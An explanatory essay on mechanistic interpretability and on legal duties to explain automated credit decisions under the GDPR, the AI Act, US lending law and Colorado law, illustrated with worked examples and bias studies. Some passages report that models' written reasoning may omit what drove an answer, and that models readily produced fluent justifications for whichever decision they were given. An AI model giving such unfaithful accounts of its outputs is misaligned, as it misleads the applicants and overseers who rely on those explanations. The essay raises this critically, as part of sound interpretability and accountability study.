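# Mechanistic interpretability as a route to transparency in language systems

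## What a mechanistic explanation is, and whom it might serve

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's output by the computations inside the network. Today it mainly studies language models, which predict how a text continues and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write the procedure that trains such a model, but the model itself is a set of unlabeled numbers produced by the training, billions of them in the larger models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

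The gap matters to more people than the engineers. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, mention language models that process credit applications and models that help physicians with diagnoses. A person who loses out in such a decision may want to know why, and so may the official who has to defend it. Only some ways of answering them involve examining the model's internals. To see what that adds, we need a rough picture of what happens between the input text and the output.

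### From a text to the next word

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network design from 2017. Given the unfinished sentence "Her income was too", the model first splits it into tokens, the words or word fragments in its fixed vocabulary. In this example, we assume each word is one token. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, called the embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position. Each layer then adds to the numbers in that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at a given layer for a given text is the activation at that layer.

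A model often has dozens of layers, applied in sequence, and each has two parts. One part, a set of attention heads, moves information between tokens. For every token, a head scores how well that token's "query" matches its own "key" and the key of each earlier token, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It adds information from those tokens to the running total in proportion to the weights. If the scores at "too" are 0, 2, 0 and 1 for the four words in order, the weights are about 8%, 61%, 8% and 22%, so what this head adds at "too" comes mostly from "income".

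The other part of the layer is a bank of neurons (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which works on each token separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and, if the sum is high enough, adds its own fixed list of numbers in proportion. Apart from a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues also omit from their notation, the whole layer amounts to

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

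where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activation before the layer, $h_\ell$ the activation after it, and $h'_\ell$ the activation once the heads have added their share.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model has a single layer and its activations have only three numbers, where a real model's would have thousands. "Too" starts out as (0.1, 0, 0.2). The head with the weights above adds (0.6, 0, 0.1), and another head, which attends to "Her", adds (0, 0.5, 0), making (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). A neuron that sums the first and third numbers gets 1.0 and adds (0.2, 0, 0.5), so the final activation is (0.9, 0.5, 0.8). To choose the next word, the model scores each word in the vocabulary by multiplying this activation by the word's list of weights and adding up the products. If "low" has the weights (2, 0, 1.5) and "high" has (0, 0, 2.5), their scores are 3.0 and 2.0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities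 by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. If these are the only two words in the vocabulary, the probabilities are 73% for "low" and 27% for "high". The model picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Each component only adds to the total, so the score of 3.0 for "low" splits exactly into parts: 0.5 from the starting embedding, 1.35 from the "income" head, nothing from the "Her" head and 1.15 from the neuron. Barez and colleagues count this additive structure among the main reasons transformers suit mechanistic analysis. But the split doesn't explain much yet, because the neuron's 1.15 depends on what the "income" head supplied before it, and a real model would have a very large number of such contributions, most with no obvious meaning.

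### Probes, directions and interventions

In the example, the second number in the activation shows whether the sentence is about a woman or a man. It is 0.5 here and, say, −0.5 for "His income was too". In a real model, nobody knows in advance which numbers hold this information, so researchers train a probe. They run the model on many texts labelled as being about a woman or a man, save the activations, and fit a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that predicts the label from the numbers. If the classifier does well on new texts, the activations contain the information.

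A cheaper recipe, the difference of means, ends in much the same place. One averages the activations for texts with the concept, averages them for comparison texts without it, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

If the averages are (0.7, 0.5, 0.4) for women and (0.7, −0.5, 0.4) for men, $v$ is (0, 1, 0). This is a direction in the space of activations, and the dot product of $v$ with any activation measures how far the activation lies along it. The subtraction matters because an average over one kind of text also contains whatever all texts have in common. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a lay account of the field, omits this step and averages activations over cat contexts alone to get a "cat direction" of (0.8, 0, 0.35) for a network of three neurons. With either method, the direction also depends on which texts are used, since cats as pets and cats in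 biology might lie along different directions.

Neither recipe establishes that the model uses the information. Call the model above Model A, and let Model B be identical except that its weights for "low" are (2, 1, 1.5), so the second number now affects the output. The two models compute the same activations, so a probe for gender scores perfectly on both. To find out whether the information matters, one has to intervene by changing an activation while the model runs and observing the output.

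Researchers intervene on a model's activations in a few standard ways. Ablation removes a component or a direction. Removing a direction $v$ of length 1 from an activation $h$ gives $h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens it and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it. Patching replaces an activation, or one component's contribution to it, with the corresponding value from a run on a different text.

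| Run | Probability of "low", Model A | Probability of "low", Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Her income was too" | 73% | 82% |
| "His income was too" | 73% | 62% |
| "Her…", gender direction removed | 73% | 73% |
| "Her…", steered with $\alpha = 1$ | 73% | 92% |
| "Her…", second head's output copied from the "His" run | 73% | 62% |

Swapping "Her" for "His" exposes Model B without access to its activations. The interventions also locate the effect, which runs through the second head and along one direction. Patching the "income" head between the two sentences would change nothing, because both contain that word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers repeat such interventions over many components, hoping to isolate circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out one behaviour.

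Calderon and Reichart repeat the standard warning about probes, that a model may encode a property without using it for its prediction. A good score can also reflect the probe rather than the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that without proper experimental design, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

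Interventions can also be hard to interpret, mostly when they don't change the output. If removing a direction has no effect, the model may not use the concept, as in Model A. But the model may also represent the concept along another direction, or other components may make up for the loss, which researchers call the hydra effect. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request along a single direction, but this doesn't show that the model represents refusal only along that direction. When an intervention does change the output, researchers also need to check what else it disrupted. If removing the gender direction also wrecked the model's grammar, they could hardly conclude that the loss of gender information caused the change.

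### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts a researcher chooses to look for. It is hard to discover a model's other concepts by examining its neurons one at a time, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts in an activation than the activation has numbers, by using directions that overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues insist that this is still a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed responses can arise in other ways.

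The sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo the packing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, each feature ideally standing for one concept. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

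ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths, which penalizes every active feature. Designers usually hold each feature's direction to length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

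In a small example, each activation has two numbers, and there are three features, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions and no offset. Given the activation (−1.2, 1.6), it computes −1.2, 2.0 and −0.56, and ReLU leaves $z$ = (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the original activation. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2. The strengths (1.2, 3, 1) would also rebuild the activation exactly, but the loss would be 0.52, so training favours the description with a single feature.

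The penalty also makes trained autoencoders tend to understate how strongly a feature is present. For example, a strength of 1.95 instead of 2 misses the activation slightly but has a lower loss, 0.1975. The top-*k* autoencoder, a variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features. Barez and colleagues find that values of *k* between 32 and 150 are common.

The result is a numbered list of features. To name a feature, people or other language models look at the texts on which it is strongest and guess what they have in common. They then have to test the guess by strengthening or removing the feature. Barez and colleagues warn that many features may prove non-causal or illusory. Attribution graphs are also built from features, and show which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

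### Explaining from the outside

Most people who want an explanation of a model's output don't use mechanistic methods. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, score the words of the input instead. LIME makes many copies of the text with different words missing, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. A word's weight in the formula is its importance score. SHAP estimates how much the output changes when a word is added to those already present, averaged over the orders in which the words could be added.

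Either tool would give "Her" a share of the prediction in Model B and none in Model A. For a four-word sentence, that is nearly as good as the interventions, and it requires only the ability to run the model. But a longer application might never say "her" and instead mention maternity leave and a women's college. The scores would then go to separate words and would not show whether the model combined those words into one internal representation of gender. Calderon and Reichart add that a score for every token overwhelms lay readers as the text grows. According to Barez and colleagues, different attribution methods can also give substantially different results for the same prediction.

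Another option is to ask the model for an explanation. Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that anyone can read, before they answer. The model then computes its answer partly from this passage, so the passage may well influence the answer. But the model generates the passage by the same next-word process as all its other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the passage mentions what settled the answer. A lending model with Model B's sensitivity to gender could write a fluent paragraph about debts and salary without mentioning gender. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, consider it unclear whether such reasoning is faithful to the output. Calderon and Reichart, who rely on other researchers' experiments, report that the field regards it as unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes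 a trade-off between explanations that a model writes about itself, which are accessible to many people but may not reflect the real process, and mechanistic explanations, which are accessible mainly to people with advanced expertise.

### Narrow and broad senses of "mechanistic"

The term "mechanistic interpretability" can mislead readers about what kind of evidence a study provides. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, introduced it in 2020 to distinguish his group's work on circuits from methods that highlight the important pixels of an image. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify two technical senses of the term. In the narrow sense, research must discover causal mechanisms between input and output in the model's intermediate representations, while the broad sense covers any research on a model's internals. They also find two cultural senses, one for work by the community that grew up around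 the term and a later one for all interpretability research. A probe on its own is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction, and count a probe as mechanistic once somebody uses the direction it finds to intervene on the model.

The induction head is a well-known finding that meets the narrow standard. Given the sequence "ABABA", a model predicts "B" because some attention heads search for an earlier "A" and others, working with them, attend to the token after it. Some researchers want to restrict the term further, to explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that induction heads would not meet this stricter standard, because the account does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict "B" again.

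A person who wants the reason for a decision needs an explanation in the narrow sense. A model's representation of an applicant's gender is a reason for a refusal only if the refusal depended on it.

### Recipients, and what they can ask

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) list five audiences for such explanations, from developers to policymakers, and the kind of output each needs. The list does not include the person affected by a decision. Its "end users" choose whether to trust or override an output, which assumes that they operate the system, whereas a loan applicant may never see the system. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) does treat the patient as a separate audience from the doctor.

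A person affected by a decision wants that one decision explained in everyday words, and may have a legal claim to reasons. The professional user (a loan officer, a physician) and the deployer (the organisation that uses the model) have to decide whether to rely on an output, and need an explanation in the terms of their trade. In an example from Orgad and colleagues, a radiologist asks whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and has no use for a list of pixels. An auditor or regulator looks for patterns over many decisions. Calderon and Reichart expect regulators to prefer methods that ignore the model's internals, because the same test then works on every model. The developer is the only recipient who can change the model, and most mechanistic research so far has been read by developers.

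Calderon and Reichart used a language model to sort about 2,000 interpretability papers by method. Among the 2023 and 2024 papers that involved large language models, 15.2% of those in language-technology research took a mechanistic approach, compared with 2.6% in other fields, where 48.7% relied on explanations in natural language. They attribute the difference partly to a lack of interest in internals and partly to convenient software. The papers from other fields were written by researchers in areas such as medicine and economics, not by patients or borrowers, so the figures show who has adopted the methods but not whom the results could serve if someone else explained them.

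An explanation's value to any of these people depends on four things. The first is faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation identifies what actually produced the output. Under Orgad and colleagues' test, changing the components that the explanation names should change the output as predicted and leave unrelated behaviour the same. The explanation "Gender raised the probability of 'low' from 73% to 82%" passes this test for Model B.

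Completeness is a separate matter. The same sentence leaves out the "income" head and the neuron, which contributed more to the score. Some omission is unavoidable. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete account of a complicated causal system would be burdensome and counterproductive, so one has to ask whether the missing part would change the recipient's mind.

Orgad and colleagues treat intelligibility as independent of faithfulness. They give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding that helps nobody, even though it could be true.

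Finally, an explanation is useful for action if it leads to a decision that people would not otherwise have made. Of the criteria, this one depends most on who receives the explanation. Research on recourse studies the affected person's ability to change a decision by acting on the explanation, and its stock example is a loan applicant who raises her income and gets the loan. If a bank refused her because of a model like Model B, knowing about the gender direction would not help her reapply, but it would give her grounds for a complaint. It would also give the loan officer a reason to override the output and the developer a direction to remove.

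## A refused phone contract: what the law asks of an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells automated credit assessments, had rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, identified in the court record only as CK, wanted to know why. Her case went through Austrian authorities and courts for years and led to a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet had used a scoring formula, but the same rules would apply if a language model had produced the score.

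CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company had told her only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, claiming that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found the company's explanation insufficient, and its decision became final. Dun & Bradstreet still disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered the company's duty fulfilled, so CK went to court.

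This time the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out exactly what the company should hand over, so it appointed an expert. The expert asked for the personal data behind each factor in the score (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this, the company was also to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

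The Vienna court had good reason to want the explanation checked. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation she received was easy to understand but apparently unfaithful to that assessment.

### What the Court of Justice required

CK's claim rests on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Vienna court asked what makes information meaningful, and the Court of Justice of the European Union began by comparing the regulation's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", and the Romanian uses "relevant". The English and German words can mean both intelligible and of some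 value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary.

They concluded that a person has "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough on its own, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. So giving CK only the formula on the expert's list would not have been enough.

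However complicated the process, the company must enable the person to understand which of her personal data went into the decision. The press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The corresponding paragraph of the judgment doesn't include those words, and the press release isn't binding.

The judges suggested that, for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The court does not have to accept such an explanation. A Swiss banking-law commentary, CDBF's *Automated individual decision*, welcomes the option and refers to a 2018 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed these "counterfactual explanations" as a way to explain decisions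 without examining the system's internals. A company can produce them by changing the input and running its system again, so it may be able to satisfy the GDPR without mechanistic interpretability.

But the explanation has to describe the process that produced the refusal. The judges noted that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the good result it had reported, supposedly obtained by equal weighting, differed from the bad one the phone operator relied on.

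A company that wants to protect a trade secret must now give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which, rather than the company, weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. An Austrian provision was incompatible with the GDPR because it denied access, as a rule, whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

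In effect, the ruling makes faithfulness and intelligibility conditions of a lawful explanation and requires much less completeness than the expert did. Its standard for usefulness comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The judges reasoned that she can't do this effectively unless she understands why the decision was made. The explanation must therefore help her contest the decision, which is a different aim from helping her get a better result next time.

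Under an earlier ruling from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the word "solely" need not exclude CK, even though the operator and not Dun & Bradstreet turned her down. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract.

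### The AI Act, and the dates that moved

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two further duties to explain, owed to different people. The first, in Article 13, is owed to the deployer and entitles a refused applicant to nothing. The provider of a high-risk AI system (usually the company that developed it) must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use.

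Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from Agent Liability EU, points out that the right still applies when a human makes the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR would probably still govern a fully automated refusal. CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could help determine how much an Article 86 explanation has to contain.

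Researchers sometimes confuse these duties. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, writes that Article 13 requires justifications that let people understand and contest decisions, and that it is fully enforceable from August 2026. The description fits Article 86 better, and the date for Article 13 has since changed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 13. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Credit assessment is one of the Annex III uses, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms.

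Article 86 is in another chapter, and the Omnibus does not amend it, since its list of amendments skips from Article 77 to Article 95. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since the act's general start date of 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether anybody can use it yet. The article covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the provision that classifies those systems as high-risk, Article 6(2), has been postponed. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the annex already lists credit scoring, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

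A transitional rule makes the applicant's position worse. Under Article 111(2), as the European Parliament and Council amended it, the act reaches operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the new date only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. Deployers count as operators. On a literal reading, a private bank that starts using a credit model in 2026 and keeps its design might never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

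### Specific reasons under American law

American credit law applies whether or not a lender uses AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she may request them. The lender can't simply cite its internal standards or a failing score.

According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving an applicant more than four reasons for a refusal is unlikely to help her. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. But it must disclose every principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of her car.

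The commentary also describes how to find the reasons when a lender uses a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor. One accepted method compares the applicant's points with the average for people who narrowly passed. Suppose she got 10 points for employment, where they averaged 25, and 18 points for existing debts, where they averaged 20. Employment ranks first because she fell short by 15 points there and by only 2 on debts. A language model awards no points, so a lender that uses one could instead look for the reasons by editing the file and running the model again, applying a tool such as SHAP, or intervening on the activations.

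The lender could also ask the model to explain the refusal, which is the easiest method and the least safe. Veldanda gave five language models 80 scenarios, 20 of them about credit, and asked them to justify a decision that was already fixed. The experiment also asked them to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario. They almost always did, and the few missing justifications were due to technical errors. A lender that asks for reasons after a decision can apparently get fluent ones for either outcome.

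Veldanda mainly wanted to know whether a person's name affects the explanation. Changing only the name changed the explanation's length by about 30 words on average, with a median of 13.5. The significance test only checks whether such differences exceed zero, and almost any effect of a changed name would pass it. It shows that explanations vary with the name, but doesn't by itself show that some groups get worse ones.

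In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, took the view that lenders had to give specific reasons however complex their algorithms were. They couldn't just choose the closest item on the bureau's sample form if the real reason wasn't there. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, but lenders no longer have the bureau's guidance on how that requirement applies to complex models.

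Colorado will add its own duty for decisions made from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the law, which substantially revises the state's earlier AI act, on 14 May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lending, housing, employment and several other fields. If an automated system materially influenced a refusal, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

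The bill doesn't expressly require the reasons for the refusal, though the 2024 act would have required the principal ones. Colorado's attorney general still has to adopt rules on the content of these notices by 1 January 2027, and could make the requirements stricter.

A refused person can also correct factual errors in her data, though not predictions or scores, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs the authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. Trade secrets get stronger protection than in the EU, because the deployer may withhold them without first showing them to an authority, as long as it tells the person so. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

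Lenders that already send a federal credit notice don't have to send a second one if the federal notice also meets the Colorado requirements. An ordinary list of reasons would not meet them, because it leaves out the system's role.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank gives its loan files to a language model and automatically refuses a loan whenever the model's probability of "refuse" is above 50%. One applicant earns €2,100 a month and pays €640 a month towards existing debts. She started her current job eight months ago, after a fourteen-month break to care for a child. The break shows in her covering letter, the dates on her payslips and some payments of parental allowance on a bank statement. The model gives "refuse" a probability of 71%, so the bank refuses her the loan.

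An analyst at the bank then changes one thing at a time, in the file or inside the model, with these invented results:

| Change | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Debt payments of €410 a month instead of €640 | 48% |
| One more year in the current job | 66% |
| Covering letter deleted | 65% |
| All three traces of the break deleted | 43% |
| "Interrupted employment" direction removed from the activations | 44% |
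| Random direction removed from the activations | 71% |

The bank drafts three explanations:

- The mechanistic finding: "At layer 20, this file has a high value along a direction for interrupted employment. Removing the direction lowers the probability of refusal from 71% to 44%."
- The list of reasons, which the model wrote when the bank asked it: "High debt payments in relation to income. Short time in current job."
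- The statement of what would have changed the result: "If your debt payments had been €410 a month instead of €640, we would have granted the loan."

The assessments below are interpretations of the legal texts, not settled law. For comparison, they assume that all of these laws apply to the bank.

| Duty | Mechanistic finding | List of reasons | What would have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
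| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Too technical | Intelligible but misleading | Intelligible and true, perhaps too selective |
| AI Act Article 13 | Useful if it holds for many files | Too specific to one file | Too specific to one file |
| AI Act Article 86 | Too technical, and no mention of the model's role | Misstates the main elements, and no mention of the role | Covers one element, and no mention of the role |
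| ECOA and Regulation B | Too technical | Right form, but a principal reason is missing | A principal reason is missing |
| Colorado, notice to the applicant | No mention of the role | No mention of the role | No mention of the role |
| Colorado, information for a reviewer | Useful with a translation | Misleading | Useful but partial |

The list of reasons looks most like a normal refusal letter and is the worst of the three. Another year in the job would have moved the probability by only five points, but the list omits the break, which accounts for 28 points. Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to leave out a principal reason, and the list also falls short under the GDPR because it doesn't describe the principles the bank actually applied. A corrected list would read "existing debt payments; break in employment". The applicant could then ask whether the bank had penalised her for looking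 after a child, which might be sex discrimination.

The statement about debt payments is true, and she can act on it by paying off some of her debts. It's also the kind of information that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested. But the bank chose which change to report, and it could also have truthfully told her that she would have got the loan without the break. The judges referred to variation in "the personal data taken into account", which arguably means more than the one variation that suits the bank. Since the explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, the bank should probably report both changes.

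Hardly any applicant could understand the mechanistic finding as it stands, which is the same defect the formula had in CK's case. The bank could translate it as "The model counted the break in your employment against you. Without the break, we would have granted the loan." This translation contains only a reason and a statement of what would have changed the result, and the applicant doesn't need to hear about directions or layers. The finding matters to her as evidence that the translation is true.

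Removing the direction is useful evidence here because it showed that the model had combined the three traces, which outside tests could easily have missed. If the analyst had deleted only the covering letter, the probability would have fallen to 65% and the break would have looked unimportant. But an analyst who thought to delete all three traces would have reached the same conclusion without access to the activations, and none of these laws requires the bank to look inside the model if it can find the true reasons another way.

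The finding also depends on whether the direction is named accurately. "Interrupted employment" is a researcher's label, and the direction might respond to childcare in particular but not to a year spent at university. Legally, these are very different reasons. To find out, the analyst could replace the childcare with a period of study of the same length and run the model again. If the break had been due to illness, Article 22(4) of the GDPR would matter too. It bars fully automated decisions based on health data, with exceptions for explicit consent and for laws that serve a substantial public interest. The letters and bank statements that a language model reads may well contain facts that no company would ask for on an application form.

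Article 13 of the AI Act calls for more general information than a result from one file. If a developer found that the model weighs employment breaks heavily across thousands of files, that finding would be worth including in the instructions for use, so that the bank could interpret the model's refusals or decide not to rely on them.

Every version also lacks a plain statement of the model's role, which Article 86 and the Colorado law require. One more sentence would supply it: "A language model assessed your file, and we refused the loan automatically because of its output."

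Now suppose a loan officer reads the model's recommendation and signs the refusal. The bank could argue the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant would have to show that the officer's signature was a formality or that the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling covers her case. Article 86 was written for decisions with a person in charge, so its uncertain start date would matter more to her. ECOA still applies. The Colorado law does too if the model's output materially influenced the decision, but it would not cover a tool that only summarised the file for the officer.

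In all these versions the applicant, like CK, has no way to check the explanation she gets. She can't run the bank's model, so she couldn't tell a false list of reasons from a true one. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the bank would have to give the secret parts to a court or a data protection authority. An expert with access to the model itself, and not just documents about it, could repeat the analyst's tests, though whether regulators can get that access is a separate problem.

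## A biography classifier that relied on gender

The bank and its analyst are fictional, but researchers have run tests of this kind on real models, and gender bias was one of their first subjects. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for it in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They borrowed their method from medical statistics. A drug can affect a patient's health directly, but if it also gives her headaches, she may take aspirin, which has effects of its own. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In GPT-2, a change in the text corresponds to the drug, and a component such as a neuron or an attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

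In the worked example, GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and with "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

The indirect effect of a component is the effect that passes through it. To measure it, researchers keep the text "The nurse said that" and patch in the component's value from "The man said that". Suppose that patching one neuron raises "he" to 4% and lowers "she" to 20%. The ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 to 0.20, so the neuron's indirect effect is 0.20/0.14 − 1, or about 0.43. To measure the direct effect, researchers change the text and hold the neuron at its old value.

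Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. In GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching them all. Patching about 4% of the neurons likewise matched the effect of patching every neuron. But the effects of single neurons, measured separately, came to only 4.0, while patching all the neurons together gave 112.3. Anyone who ranks neurons one at a time may therefore miss most of their combined effect.

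The total effect is also an odd measure of prejudice, because "man" determines the pronoun by definition. In the example, a model that gave "he" and "she" equal chances after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 12.1. A list of influential neurons is little use as an explanation, because it doesn't show what the neurons respond to.

### Professors, nurses and a misleading training set

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measured the same kind of effect for the features of sparse autoencoders, which people can more often understand. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), is meant to correct a classifier that has learned to rely on something it shouldn't, when the labelled data normally used to correct it isn't available.

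To create a classifier that relied on gender, the researchers used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses, but every professor in its training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier that sorted men from women would therefore have made no mistakes in training.

The language model was Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 70 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 Small. Marks and colleagues left the model unchanged. They took its activations near the end of the network, averaged them over each biography, and trained a logistic regression on the averages. The classifier is a probe like those described earlier, except that here its output is the decision.

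### Estimating the effect of every feature

The next step was to find the features that the classifier depended on. Let $m$ be the classifier's error on one biography, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct profession. The indirect effect of a feature with strength $a$ is the change in the error when one sets the feature to zero:

$$\text{IE} = m(\text{feature set to } 0) - m(\text{feature at } a)$$

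A large positive value means that the classifier needed the feature to get the label right. Calculating this exactly takes a separate run for every feature, and the autoencoders for even this small model have hundreds of thousands of features. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated it from the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes when the feature's strength changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all the features together. Multiplying each gradient by the distance the feature would move gives the estimate:

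$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{new}} - a)$$

In ablation, $a_{\text{new}}$ is zero. To compare two texts, one sets $a_{\text{new}}$ to the feature's strength in the other text, a technique called attribution patching.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the feature's strength falls to zero, so it can be badly wrong when the classifier is confident. Suppose a feature for the word "she" has a strength of 2 in a nurse's biography, and the classifier's score for "nurse" is three times that strength, minus one. The score is 5, which makes the probability of "nurse" 99.3%. Without the feature, the score would be −1 and the probability 27%. The error would rise from 0.007 to 1.313, so the true effect is about 1.31. But at a strength of 2, a slight change in strength barely affects the error. The gradient is only −0.02, so the estimated effect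 is −0.02 × (0 − 2) = 0.04.

Integrated gradients, a method that takes more computation, averages the gradient at several points between the new strength and the old one. With ten points, the estimate in this example is 1.53, which is too high but the right order of magnitude. Marks and colleagues compared both methods with exact effects on 30 inputs from a grammar task. The simple estimate was mostly good but too low in the earliest parts of the network. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so the researchers used that method for the biographies.

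They added up each feature's estimated effects over the tokens of a biography, averaged the totals over many biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average exceeded a threshold.

### Fifty-five features removed

The researchers then examined the 67 features by hand to see whether each had anything to do with being a professor or a nurse. For each feature, they looked at the passages in a large collection of general text where it was strongest, and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it.

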